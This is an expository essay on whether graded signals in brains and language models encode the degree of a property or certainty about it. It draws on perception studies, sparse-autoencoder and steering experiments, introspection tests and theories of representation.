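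Researchers often don't specify whether a stronger response means a higher degree or greater certainty. According to *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, an informal guide for newcomers, the size of a direction corresponds to the "strength or importance" of a concept, but neither word distinguishes degree from certainty.

A similar problem arises with nerve cells. Visual cells fire less when stripes are faint, and the tilt of faint stripes is also harder to judge. Weaker activity in a group of these cells therefore goes with both lower contrast and less certainty about tilt.

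### Where activity peaks and how high it is

Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006) proposed probabilistic population codes, a theory of how nerve cells represent certainty. It starts from the fact that the same stimulus produces a different pattern of spikes each time, so any one pattern could have come from several stimuli, some more likely than others. Uncertainty is low if only a narrow range of stimuli could plausibly have produced the pattern, and high if a wide range could (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018, *The Redemption of Noise*).

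Suppose that a row of cells signals the position of an object, and each cell's average response falls off in a bell curve of width *w* around its preferred position. If the noise is Poisson, the cells vary independently and their preferred positions are evenly spaced, each spike multiplies the likelihood of every position by the bell curve of the cell that fired. Multiplying many bell curves gives a narrower one, with

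centre = Σ *r*ᵢ*s*ᵢ ÷ Σ *r*ᵢ and standard deviation = *w* ÷ √(Σ *r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the number of spikes from cell *i* and *s*ᵢ is its preferred position. As with the cells that prefer different sound levels, doubling every count leaves the centre unchanged, but it also makes the standard deviation about 30% smaller. The position of the activity therefore carries the value, and its height carries the certainty.

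The table gives made-up spike counts for five cells with a width of 10 degrees. Cells with preferred positions further out stay silent.

| Evidence | −20° | −10° | 0° | 10° | 20° | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0° | 2.5° |
| Dim view | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0° | 5° |
| Faint sound | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10° | 5° |
| Clear view plus faint sound | 0 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2° | 2.2° |

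The last row adds the spikes from the clear view and the faint sound. The estimate of 2 degrees matches the one calculated using probability theory, because it gives the clear view four times as much weight as the sound. Ma and colleagues showed that groups of nerve cells could combine evidence this way just by adding their inputs.

But contrast and attention also change how strongly cells respond. Simple addition still works if these factors scale the mean and variance of the responses together, and if changing the stimulus only shifts the pattern of activity along the row. Echeveste and Lengyel report that experiments have confirmed a central prediction, that a weighted sum of responses can recover the stimulus even when a property such as contrast varies. However, these experiments varied at most one such property, and theoretical work suggests that the method could easily fail with the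 richer variation of natural scenes.

There is also indirect evidence that the total number of spikes affects confidence. In *A signature of neural coding at human perceptual limits*, Bays (2016) examined people's errors in judging the orientation of barely visible patterns. The errors departed from a normal distribution in the way that a population code with weak activity predicts. Variation in total spiking could also explain why people are more precise when they are more confident. In the table, if a dim object happened to produce 16 spikes instead of 4, the judgement would typically be more accurate and more confident.

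Strong activity is not a reliable sign of certainty in general. According to *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, a cell's average spike count carries the feature, while fluctuations in the cell's gain (how strongly it responds overall) carry the uncertainty. *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation* predicts that activity increases with uncertainty, because an observer who is unsure about the surroundings has more to learn from the next stimulus. This doesn't strictly conflict with Ma and colleagues' theory, which concerns what the response reveals after the stimulus arrives rather than the observer's uncertainty beforehand.

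The theory of Ma and colleagues suits quantities that a population codes with cells that prefer different values. If cells prefer different sound levels, which cells fire most could signal the level, and how much they fire could signal the certainty. In a rate code, how much the cells fire already signals the level. If 20 spikes mean a quiet sound and 60 a loud one, 30 spikes can't also mean that the sound is probably loud, so certainty about the level needs a separate signal.

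### Does attention make a pattern look stronger?

Attention can make visual cells fire more even when the stimulus stays the same. If the brain treated the extra firing only as greater certainty, an attended pattern would be easier to judge but look no stronger. If it treated the extra firing as a higher degree, the pattern would seem to have more contrast. Hermann von Helmholtz and William James believed that attention intensifies sensations, while Fechner denied it.

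Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) briefly showed people two tilted striped patterns, one on each side of the point where they were looking. Just before the patterns appeared, a small cue either drew attention to one side or appeared in the centre. The cue gave no information about which pattern had more contrast. People then reported the tilt of whichever pattern seemed to have more contrast, which kept them focused on tilt although the experimenters were studying contrast.

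A cued pattern with 6% contrast looked like an uncued one with 8.5%, and a cued pattern with 22% looked like an uncued one with 28%. The effect disappeared when the patterns appeared half a second after the cue, by which time this kind of attention has faded. When the experimenters asked which pattern had less contrast, people chose the cued one less often, so they weren't simply favouring the cued side.

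Carrasco and colleagues suggest that attention shifts a cell's response curve towards lower contrasts, as earlier recordings had found. Suppose a cell follows the Naka–Rushton equation with *n* = 2, and attention lowers its half-saturation contrast from 20% to about 14%. Its response to a pattern at 6% contrast then rises from 0.08 to 0.15 of the maximum, the same as its response to an unattended pattern at 8.5%.

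People also judged the tilt of cued patterns more accurately. The same extra activity could therefore make people more certain about tilt while raising the apparent degree of another property. It should not make a pattern look more tilted, because orientation depends on which cells fire most. *Saliency Changes Appearance* therefore checks for bias by asking people which of two bars is more tilted when one stands out by its luminance. If they tended to choose the bar that stood out, the likely explanation would be bias, not a change in appearance.

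The main objection to Carrasco and colleagues' conclusion is that people who are unsure which pattern has more contrast might be biased towards the one that caught their attention, even if both look the same. Schneider and Malik (2021) argue that comparisons can't rule out this bias, because a shift in the threshold for choosing a pattern has the same effect on people's answers as a change in its apparent contrast. Schneider and Komlos (2008), in *Attention biases decisions but does not alter appearance*, instead asked people whether two patterns had equal contrast. If attention raised apparent contrast, equal patterns should have looked unequal when one was cued, but the cue had no measurable effect.

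*Attentional Effects on Phenomenological Appearance* (Anderson, 2016) reproduced the original effect but also found signs of bias. People occasionally chose a cued pattern of about 6% contrast over an uncued one of 22%. When they judged a pattern's contrast instead of comparing two patterns, the cue made no difference.

Zhang, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Transient Attention Does Change the Appearance*, tried to prevent bias by telling people whether to choose the higher or the lower contrast only after the patterns had disappeared. With attention, a pattern at 22% contrast looked like 26.8%, but one at 60% looked like only 51.7%. The effect at 22% supports a change in appearance. The drop at 60% is difficult to explain if attention simply strengthens every response and people see a stronger response as more contrast.

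In a larger study, *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to adjust the contrast of a second pattern until it matched a faint one they had just seen. Sometimes there had been no pattern, so people could answer zero. The average answer therefore depends on both how often people reproduce any pattern and how much contrast they give it when they do. If 90 of 100 answers are above zero and those 90 average 0.3, the overall average is 0.27. It is also about 0.27 if only 70 are above zero but those 70 average 0.38.

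The researchers fitted a model that separated these two components. The attention cue mainly raised the contrast of the patterns that people reproduced. Making patterns more common, or penalising people for missing them, mainly made people more willing to reproduce something. In a later experiment, people didn't have to report whether a pattern was present. The effect of making patterns more common disappeared, but the effect of the cue remained. This is good evidence that attention changes how faint patterns look, although reproductions can also be biased. It doesn't rule out bias in the earlier comparisons.

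### Relevance at different activation levels

In artificial networks, researchers can examine what the texts that weakly activate a feature have in common. Templeton and colleagues did this for four Claude 3 Sonnet features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They took about 1,000 activations of each feature and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the text matched the feature's description, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly fits the text).

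Texts that strongly activated a feature all matched its description well, but the match got worse as activation fell. For example, texts that weakly activated the transport feature included instructions about which holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

If activation tracked only degree, we would expect a different pattern. "Slightly annoyed" and "incandescent with rage" are both plainly about anger, so both should score 3 for relevance. If a feature tracked degree, the texts that activated it weakly should still be relevant but describe milder anger. If it tracked certainty, those texts should include ambiguous scenes, some of which might suggest extreme anger. The drop in relevance at weaker activations therefore points towards certainty.

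Weak activations can also be less relevant to a feature's concept because features interfere with each other. Suppose the directions for anger and sport are not quite at right angles, and a sport activation of 20 adds 2 along the anger direction. A report of a calm football match would then weakly activate the anger feature without the model representing anger as even slightly likely. The relevance scores also can't distinguish uncertainty from relatedness, because a text that might be about the Golden Gate Bridge and one plainly about another San Francisco landmark could both score 2.

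The four features are also poor tests of degree, because something like the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't come in degrees. An anger feature might behave differently.

The method also selects texts that activate the feature and then examines what they contain. Testing whether activation follows degree requires selecting texts that express known degrees of the property and measuring the feature's response. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found it harder to measure how reliably a feature responds to texts that fit its description.

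They also consider very weak activations not especially meaningful, and note that setting them to zero can make a feature more specific with little loss in reconstruction. Removing these activations is reasonable if they are mostly interference, but if some of them represent mild anger, it would remove the cases needed to test whether the feature's strength tracks the degree of anger.

### How the tools change the numbers

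A sparse autoencoder can itself distort weak activations, because the penalty used in training pushes all feature activations below their true values. Anthropic calls this shrinkage in informal notes on autoencoder training. If a feature's true amount is *a*, the autoencoder's output is *f*, and the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, then the loss is lowest when *f* = *a* − λ/2. With λ = 2, amounts of 2 and 10 become 1 and 9, so a fivefold difference becomes ninefold. Any amount below 1 becomes zero. The remaining values keep their order, but a faint signal is lost whether it represented mild anger or a small chance of anger.

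Newer designs reduce shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each token. But this limit can remove the weak activations needed to measure degree. With a limit of 20, mild anger might register in a simple sentence but drop to zero in a complicated one where 20 other features are stronger. When Anthropic scored 100 features without knowing which design had produced them, the designs seemed equally interpretable. But the scorers did not see the lowest activations, which would have revealed the design, so the comparison provides little evidence about weak activations.

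Language models also contain massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the activation vector, often at particular tokens. Many of them depend little on the content of the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they can concentrate up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's activations along a single direction. If a feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with that direction, a massive activation of 500 adds 50 to a reading along the feature, which could easily hide the difference between annoyance and fury.

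Autoencoders often split this dominant direction among several features, and the split differs between training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second autoencoder trained on the same model, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Good overall reconstruction can hide this problem. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

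Removing the dominant direction before training made the top features much more consistent across runs, as did adding a penalty on activation size to a TopK autoencoder. In GPT-2, the average share of top features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The kind of penalty that causes shrinkage can make important features more reproducible, so no single design is clearly best for measuring degree. A researcher could check whether a result holds across several designs and with a probe that does not use an autoencoder.

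### Varying degree and clarity separately

A direct test would vary the degree of anger and the clarity of the evidence independently. The table continues the earlier example, with a 90% chance of anger in the clear texts and a 20% chance in the ambiguous ones.

| Text | Activation if it tracks degree | If it tracks certainty | If it tracks expected degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly mild: "She said she was slightly annoyed." | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
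| Plainly extreme: "She said she was furious." | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Ambiguously mild: "She sighed when he walked in." | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ambiguously extreme: "She screamed when he walked in." | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Comparing the plainly mild text with the ambiguously extreme one is especially informative because a feature for degree should respond more to the extreme text, while a feature for certainty should respond more to the mild one. A feature for expected degree could respond equally to both, but its response should also rise with degree when clarity is held constant, and with clarity when degree is held constant.

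People who did not write the texts would need to rate them. For each text, they could rate how likely it is that the woman is angry and how angry she would be if she were. The experimenter could then choose a set of texts across which the two ratings were unrelated.

Wording is another difficulty, because clear texts are more likely than ambiguous ones to contain emotion words. Hedges could help by changing the certainty while keeping the emotion word, as in "He was furious" and "Nobody knew whether he was furious". The hedge has to come before the point of measurement, since a language model that processes text from left to right computes its activations for a word without using what follows. If the feature responded equally to both sentences, it would not be tracking the probability of anger, though it might still track the degree of anger or just the topic.

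The closest studies of emotion in language models have not separated degree from clarity. The two tend to change together in both Sofroniew and colleagues' dose prompts and Keeman's scenes.

Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues' results also suggest examining individual responses before averaging them. A model might represent only one interpretation of each ambiguous scene, so that an anger feature had an activation of 9 on two scenes in ten and 0 on the rest. Its average would be 1.8, the same as that of a feature with an activation of 1.8 on every scene, even though the first feature was never weakly active.

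## What happens when the signal is strengthened artificially?

A signal can vary with the degree of something without affecting anything else in the system. A car's engine gets hotter when it works harder, but heating the engine won't make the car go faster. Cacioli may have found a similar case in Llama, where the layer that spaced numbers most clearly seemed to contribute little to comparing them. Researchers can test whether a signal has effects by strengthening it artificially while keeping the stimulus the same. This usually changes what people feel, and in language models it changes the text they produce.

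### Two ways to strengthen a touch

Pressing harder on the skin makes nerve fibres fire faster and also activates more of them, so it is hard to tell which change makes the touch feel stronger. Electrical pulses can change these separately, because more pulses per second make each active fibre fire more often, while longer pulses activate more fibres.

In *The Neural Basis of Perceived Intensity in Natural and Artificial Touch*, Graczyk, Schiefer and colleagues (2016) worked with two men who had lost their right hands and had electrodes around the remaining nerves in their arms. Pulses through these electrodes produced sensations that seemed to come from the missing hand. The men chose the more intense of two stimuli, rated single stimuli with numbers, and compared the sensations with the feeling of a probe pressing on the other hand. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew the stimulation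 settings during a trial.

Perceived intensity rose with both the frequency and the length of the pulses, and the highest ratings were about ten times the lowest. When the men matched the sensations to the probe, the matching depth increased roughly linearly with pulse frequency and with pulse length. The smallest increase in frequency they could notice was about 16.5 pulses per second from 50, and 29.6 from 100. Dividing each increase by its starting frequency gives Weber fractions of 0.33 and 0.30, which are nearly equal, as Weber's law predicts. For pulse length, the Weber fraction was only 0.05.

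Graczyk and colleagues explained the difference with a quantity they call the activation charge rate,

*ACR* = (*Q* − *Q*₀) × *F*,

where *Q* is the charge in each pulse, *Q*₀ is the smallest charge that produces a sensation, and *F* is the number of pulses per second. With a constant current, charge is proportional to pulse length. Suppose that pulses become noticeable at 110 microseconds. A pulse of 130 microseconds is then 20 above the threshold. Adding 6 microseconds makes the pulse less than 5% longer but increases the part above the threshold by 30%, which has the same effect on the activation charge rate as 30% more pulses per second. When the team plotted the results against this rate, the Weber fractions for frequency and pulse length no longer differed significantly, and the two sets of ratings overlapped almost completely.

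The activation charge rate is meant to estimate the total number of spikes per second in the active fibres. This works only if each pulse produces one spike in each active fibre and the number of active fibres grows in proportion to the charge above the threshold. The team supported the second assumption with a simulation of the nerve, but could not record from the men's fibres. The experiment therefore shows that a single electrical quantity predicts perceived intensity. Spike count is a plausible explanation for this relationship.

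The result also leaves open whether a given number of spikes feels equally strong everywhere on the hand. The relation between stimulation and matching depth differed across the seven electrode contacts tested, perhaps because of differences in the skin or in the electrode's distance from the fibres. In hearing, the relation between total spikes and loudness differs between low and high tones. Total firing might predict intensity well within one small group of fibres but need a different conversion for each group.

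Graczyk and colleagues used the results to argue against the "hot zone" hypothesis, which holds that perceived intensity depends only on fibres that serve the skin directly under the stimulus. If so, longer pulses should have little effect on intensity, because they mainly recruit additional fibres. But the area where the men felt the sensation stayed about the same size, so the additional fibres may have served the same patch of skin. The results are therefore stronger evidence that recruiting more fibres affects intensity than evidence about which skin those fibres must serve.

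Changing the pulses can also change the kind of sensation, an effect that *Frequency Shapes the Quality of Tactile Percepts Evoked through Electrical Stimulation* (Graczyk, Christie and colleagues, 2022) examined in seven people. Larger or longer pulses can cause pain or tingling, while faster ones also change the perceived frequency, according to *Multiplexing intensity and frequency sensations for artificial touch by modulating temporal features* (Ng, So and colleagues, 2024). Even so, in *Discriminability of multiple cutaneous and proprioceptive hand percepts evoked by intraneural stimulation*, three people with amputations could distinguish four intensities that differed only in pulse frequency. Graczyk and colleagues' earlier experiment suggests that varying both frequency and charge could provide about 20 distinguishable levels, twice as many as in Zeng's example of a cochlear implant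 user.

### More current in the cortex

Researchers can also bypass the nerves and stimulate the brain. Flesher and colleagues (2016) used electrodes to stimulate the somatosensory cortex of a man with a spinal cord injury. He felt sensations such as touch and pressure that seemed to come from his paralysed hand, and they felt stronger when the current was higher.

*Perception of microstimulation frequency in human somatosensory cortex* reports later experiments with the same man and a second participant. The man rated the sensations on his own scale, usually from 0 to 4. His ratings rose with current on all nine electrodes tested, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the increase. *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* treats the linear relation as established. But the relation holds over a limited range. A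 current of 20 microamperes was barely noticeable on most electrodes, and the frequency experiments used no current above 80 microamperes.

Pulse frequency had a less consistent effect. Varying it from 20 to 300 pulses per second significantly changed the man's ratings on 20 of 29 electrodes. The sensation was strongest at about 20 pulses per second on five of these, at about 100 on seven and at about 300 on eight. In the second participant, 15 electrodes produced stronger sensations at high frequencies and seven at low ones.

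On some electrodes, 300 pulses per second felt weaker than 20, even though the faster rate would have produced 15 times as many spikes if every pulse had produced the same number. Either total spiking in the cortex doesn't determine perceived intensity, or faster pulses produce fewer spikes each, for example because they also activate inhibitory cells. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations without recordings of the stimulated cells. The review *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* says that intensity generally rises with both current and frequency, but that the two may interact nonlinearly.

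For the first participant, faster pulses felt stronger near the detection threshold, but not always at higher currents. At 20 microamperes, 100 pulses per second felt stronger than 20 on all three groups of electrodes. At 50 and 80 microamperes, the order reversed on the electrodes that favoured low frequencies. Researchers had inferred that faster pulses always feel stronger from experiments showing that monkeys can detect them at lower currents. But how easily someone detects a weak stimulus doesn't determine how strong a clearly noticeable one feels.

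The quality of the sensation changed as well. Some electrodes produced tapping or pressure at 20 pulses per second and buzzing at 100. A participant who rates the buzzing higher may be comparing two different sensations rather than two degrees of the same one.

### How strong is strong steering?

The equivalent experiment in a language model is steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation vector as the model runs. This multiple, or coefficient, is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activation vectors. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the coefficient in three small models whose vectors have very different lengths.

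| Model | Average vector length | Largest coefficient in main range | Coefficient ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 10 | 0.29 |

A coefficient of 10 is therefore a substantial change in Llama but less than 1% of the vector's length in Qwen. Sofroniew and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the strength as a fraction of the average vector length. Other researchers multiply a concept's original vector, so a strength of 2 means twice that vector, whatever its length. The same number can mean quite different interventions in different papers.

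Even when steering strength is measured in a sensible unit, the effect may not grow in proportion to it. Because the next layer normalises the vector, further increases at high strengths add less and less to the feature and increasingly weaken the information the model needs to write a sensible reply.

### Changing a model's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion vectors affect which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 says it prefers. They had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They used these comparisons to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

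The team then steered the model at the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. The steering strength was 0.5, or half the average length of the activation vectors. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, if two activities had equal scores, the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time after a 212-point increase and about 15% of the time after a 303-point decrease.

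Without steering, an activity's score correlated at 0.71 with the activation of "blissful" and at −0.74 with that of "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, the size and direction of the steering effect closely followed these correlations (*r* = 0.85), so adding a vector that was more active for preferred activities tended to make activities more preferred. This is good evidence that the vectors, or something closely aligned with them, affect the model's choices.

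The figure of 0.85 compares different emotions at one strength, so it doesn't give a dose-response curve, which would show how preference changes as a single vector is strengthened. The "blissful" result would be the same whether preference rose steadily with the vector's strength, jumped at a strength of 0.3 and then stayed level, or peaked at 0.5 and then fell. Distinguishing these possibilities would require repeating the experiment with the same vector at several strengths.

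### Where the curves bend or break

Some effects of steering grow with its strength. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, ratings of emotional intensity mostly rose as steering became stronger. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a wider variety of curves. In Qwen, the effect of a feature that their method had labelled "humans creating art" kept changing in one direction as the steering coefficient rose.

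Another Qwen feature seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. This figure fell to zero when the feature was added at a coefficient of 1,000, although it should have risen towards 100% if the feature's strength controlled how much the model disclaimed. At 500, the model replaced the disclaimers with philosophical musings, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Gemma switched more cleanly at a coefficient of −200, where it began to speak as "we" and its text remained coherent.

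A third feature in Qwen seemed to have a similar peak, but the decline came from the text breaking down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier work by Durmus and colleagues that found a "sweet spot" of steering strengths, outside which a model's abilities get worse. Standard checks for repetition and abnormal length missed the breakdown in some conditions where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A count of pain words could keep rising as steering got stronger just because the model was repeating "agony".

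Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered with random directions that distorted the activation vectors as much as the features did. When they suppressed three features together, placeholders replaced the content of recipes and instructions. The random directions rarely caused this failure, but they did reduce the variety of words by about a third. The direction of a change therefore matters as well as its size. But because random directions also have effects, researchers need to test them to tell how much of a response is due to the feature.

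### Can a model report the strength of an injected concept?

Steering can change what a model writes without the model giving any sign that something is unusual. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report the change. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, added the vector for a word such as "dust", and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word.

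Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey saw no false alarms from the standard versions of the Claude models in 100 trials without an injection. Success rose with injection strength and then fell. At low strengths, the model usually denied detecting anything. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At higher strengths, the model often wrote about the concept without recognising the injection, or produced garbled text.

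The same injections did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't explain the successes. But the model might detect that its activations are abnormal without representing which concept is too strong. Lindsey found some support for this when he injected random vectors, though the model detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and only 9 in 100 at that length. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, although the words the model named for random and reversed vectors had no clear pattern.

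The need for longer random vectors suggests that the model doesn't respond only to the size of the disturbance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found that detection depends on which concept is injected. In the open model Gemma3-27B, a linear formula based on the concept vectors explained 44.4% of the variation in how often the model detected them. The paper also points out that naming a concept can be simple readout, since adding a "bread" direction late in the network makes the word "bread" more likely. A model could therefore combine a rough detector of abnormal activations with an ordinary tendency to name the injected word.

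Results also depend heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether models can detect earlier injections. Adding a document about introspection to the prompt reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but helped Qwen models.

None of these tests measured whether a model could tell how strong the injection was. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. They multiplied vectors of length one by a coefficient before injecting them, and the model had to classify each injection as weak (a coefficient of 1 to 5), moderate (5 to 10), strong (10 to 15) or very strong (15 or more). Its accuracy reached 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked whether the researchers had injected a concept at all, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hahami and colleagues concluded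 that the model can judge the strength of an injection more reliably than its content.

The 70% result does not establish that the model's answers changed with the strength of the injection. It comes from the best combination of layer, coefficient and vector type, in which the coefficient was always 9, so the correct answer was always "moderate". A model that always answered "moderate" would score 100% at a coefficient of 9 and 0% at 3, 12 and 16, for an average of 25%. The average across all of Hahami and colleagues' conditions was 18.3%, which does not establish it either. That is below chance, although incoherent replies also counted as wrong.

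A better test would hold the layer and the type of vector constant, vary the coefficient, and check whether the model's ratings rise with it. It would then repeat this with random vectors of the same lengths. If the ratings rose just as much for random vectors, they would reflect the size of the disturbance, but a larger rise for concept vectors would mean that they also reflect the strength of the concept.

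### Sensations and outputs

The people in the nerve and cortex experiments gave different ratings to different strengths of stimulation without knowing the settings. In the nerve experiments, the ratings also agreed with the men's choices between two stimuli and with how they matched the stimulation to pressure applied to the other hand. Few people took part, but the agreement between tasks makes it unlikely that the results came from a habit of using numbers in a particular way.

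Most steering experiments instead measure a change in the model's output. A steered model may write a more anguished story or choose a different activity, but neither is a report that anything has become stronger. A person's rating is also a kind of output, but the task is different. The participants judged how strongly the stimulation affected them, while a steered model usually writes about something else.

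Researchers could adapt the matching task for a model. They could inject different amounts of a pain vector while the model reads a neutral sentence, then ask it which of several descriptions, from a faint ache to an unbearable one, best matches the injected thought. They could vary the order of the descriptions and include random vectors. If stronger pain injections led the model to choose more severe descriptions, while random vectors did not, the result would be closer to the matches the two men made between electrical pulses and pressure on the skin.

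## When does a graded signal represent a degree?

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the physical state that carries the content. In a mercury thermometer, the vehicle is the height of the column and the content is the temperature. Researchers can describe possible vehicles by recording from nerve cells and artificial networks, and they can learn what a vehicle does by strengthening the signal. Whether the vehicle represents a degree depends partly on what a representation is, which philosophers disagree about.

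Chalmers (2025) writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that most theories of mental content appeal to information, use or both. Information concerns what makes a state vary, and use concerns what the state causes. Other theories appeal to a match between the structure of the states and the structure of what they represent.

### Varying with the degree

Tracking accounts start from the way one thing can carry information about another, as a thermometer does about temperature. They hold that a state represents a degree if it covaries with that degree under suitable conditions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that this would explain why probes seem relevant to representation, since a successful probe shows that activations carry information about a property.

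A standard measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the signal reduces uncertainty about the degree. Suppose a pain has four equally likely degrees, from mild to extreme. Identifying the degree takes two bits, or two yes-or-no answers. A signal with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for these degrees, in order, carries both bits, while one that is 1 for the lower two degrees and 5 for the upper two carries only one. But a signal with the values 3, 1, 4 and 2 also carries two bits, although it doesn't rise with severity. Mutual information ignores order, so high mutual information does not establish that a signal is a magnitude code.

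Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a more demanding relation, in which a range of states corresponds systematically to a range of conditions. His example is a brain system that learns from feedback to register the number of objects but never encounters seven objects during learning. Its state for seven still has content because it fits the pattern of the others. The scrambled signal has no such pattern. If a fifth pain fell between moderate and severe, we could not work out its signal from the values 1 and 4.

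Theories also differ about which conditions are suitable. Chalmers distinguishes teleological theories, in which content depends on the conditions where a system evolved or learned, from informational theories, in which it depends on the system's current environment. Suppose a language model feature tracked the severity of pain in the training texts but now responds mainly to capital letters in users' messages. Under a teleological theory, the feature could still represent severity, while under an informational theory there would be more reason to think its content has changed.

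The main difficulty in deciding what a signal represents is that any signal correlates with many things. The firing of a pain fibre correlates with the temperature of the skin, the risk of injury, the distance to a hot stove and the activity of cells in the spinal cord. Even a signal with an obvious purpose has several correlates. A firefly's flash indicates a receptive female to other fireflies, and Shea notes that predators use the same flash to find a small, nutritious insect.

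### What later processing relies on

Use-based accounts select among these correlations by what the signal helps the system do. Shea begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that natural selection, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilised. On his account, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system achieves such an outcome. Pulling a hand away from a stove prevents burns because the fibre's firing correlates with damaging heat. The firing also correlates with activity in the spinal cord, but that explains the success only if one adds that spinal activity correlates with heat.

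Shea applies this account to the brain's register of number, which follows Weber's law. He imagines people who learn to report a number of dots by pressing a button that many times, and a number of tones by moving a slider. Shea argues that the register represents number in general, rather than dots in one task and tones in the other, because a common register explains how people can also compare the number of dots with the number of tones. A similar argument would apply to intensity if researchers found that people use one signal to match the brightness of a light to the loudness of a sound.

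A signal can represent something even if later processing does not use it on every occasion. Shea discusses an experiment by Mante and colleagues in which monkeys watched a mixture of red and green dots, some moving left and others right. A cue told them to judge either the main colour or the main direction, and they answered with an eye movement. Activity in the prefrontal cortex varied with both colour and direction on every trial, but only the cued one affected the choice. In Shea's view the network represents both throughout, because each controls the choice in one of the tasks. So if an experiment finds that a signal has no effect on one task, the signal may still represent something that matters in another.

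One signal can also have two kinds of content. When an animal moves, its nervous system sends a command to the muscles and uses the same signal to prepare its senses for the movement. Shea calls the instruction to the muscles directive content and the description of what the body is doing, which the senses use, descriptive content. Sofroniew and colleagues' "afraid" vector could describe the danger of a Tylenol dose, direct the model to write an alarmed reply, or both.

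### Mirroring the order and spacing

On a map, towns that are closer together on paper are closer together on the ground. Artiga (2023), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, uses the name "structuralism" for the view that some representations are distinctive because a system exploits a correspondence of this kind. In Shea's notation, vehicles *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ stand for the things *f*(*v*ᵢ) and *f*(*v*ⱼ), and the correspondence holds if

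*V*(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) ↔ *H*(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ)),

where *V* is a relation between vehicles and *H* is a relation between the things they stand for. For loudness, *V* could be "has a higher firing rate than" and *H* could be "is louder than".

This condition is very easy to meet, because any two sets of the same size correspond under some relation. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond, under certain mappings, to the settlements, rivers and mountains of India. He therefore adds that later processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, that the relation in the world must matter to what the system does, and that the correspondence must help explain the system's success.

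For example, place cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another in the hippocampus, a part of the rat's brain. Before the rat sets off, the cells can fire in a sequence that follows a possible route. Shea supposes, in line with current evidence, that the rat picks the route with the shortest sequence. The links between cells would then correspond to distances on the ground, and the rat would be using that correspondence.

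Honeybee dances vary systematically with the direction of nectar, but a bee that follows one dance does not compare it with another, so Shea counts the dances as an organised set of signs, not as structural representations. The same distinction applies to intensity, because a graded signal can represent a degree without being part of a structural representation. If a pain fibre fires 10 times a second for warm metal and 20 times a second for hot metal, and each rate simply produces a reflex of a certain strength, the rates can represent degrees of heat. They become parts of a structural representation only when something later in the system compares them, for example to decide which piece of metal was hotter.

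C. R. Gallistel proposed a related theory in *The Organization of Learning* (1990). He requires a rich correspondence, in which many operations on the representations match operations on the things represented, but he also accepts correspondences that exist only through an interpretive code. Written numerals, for example, can stand for masses although the symbols have no physical order. Shea thinks this is too permissive because it would include a look-up table that stores a separate reaction to each symbol and never uses the relations between them. The objection is relevant to language models, where the pieces of text "47" and "83" have no physical order but their activation vectors can have one, which the model may or may not use.

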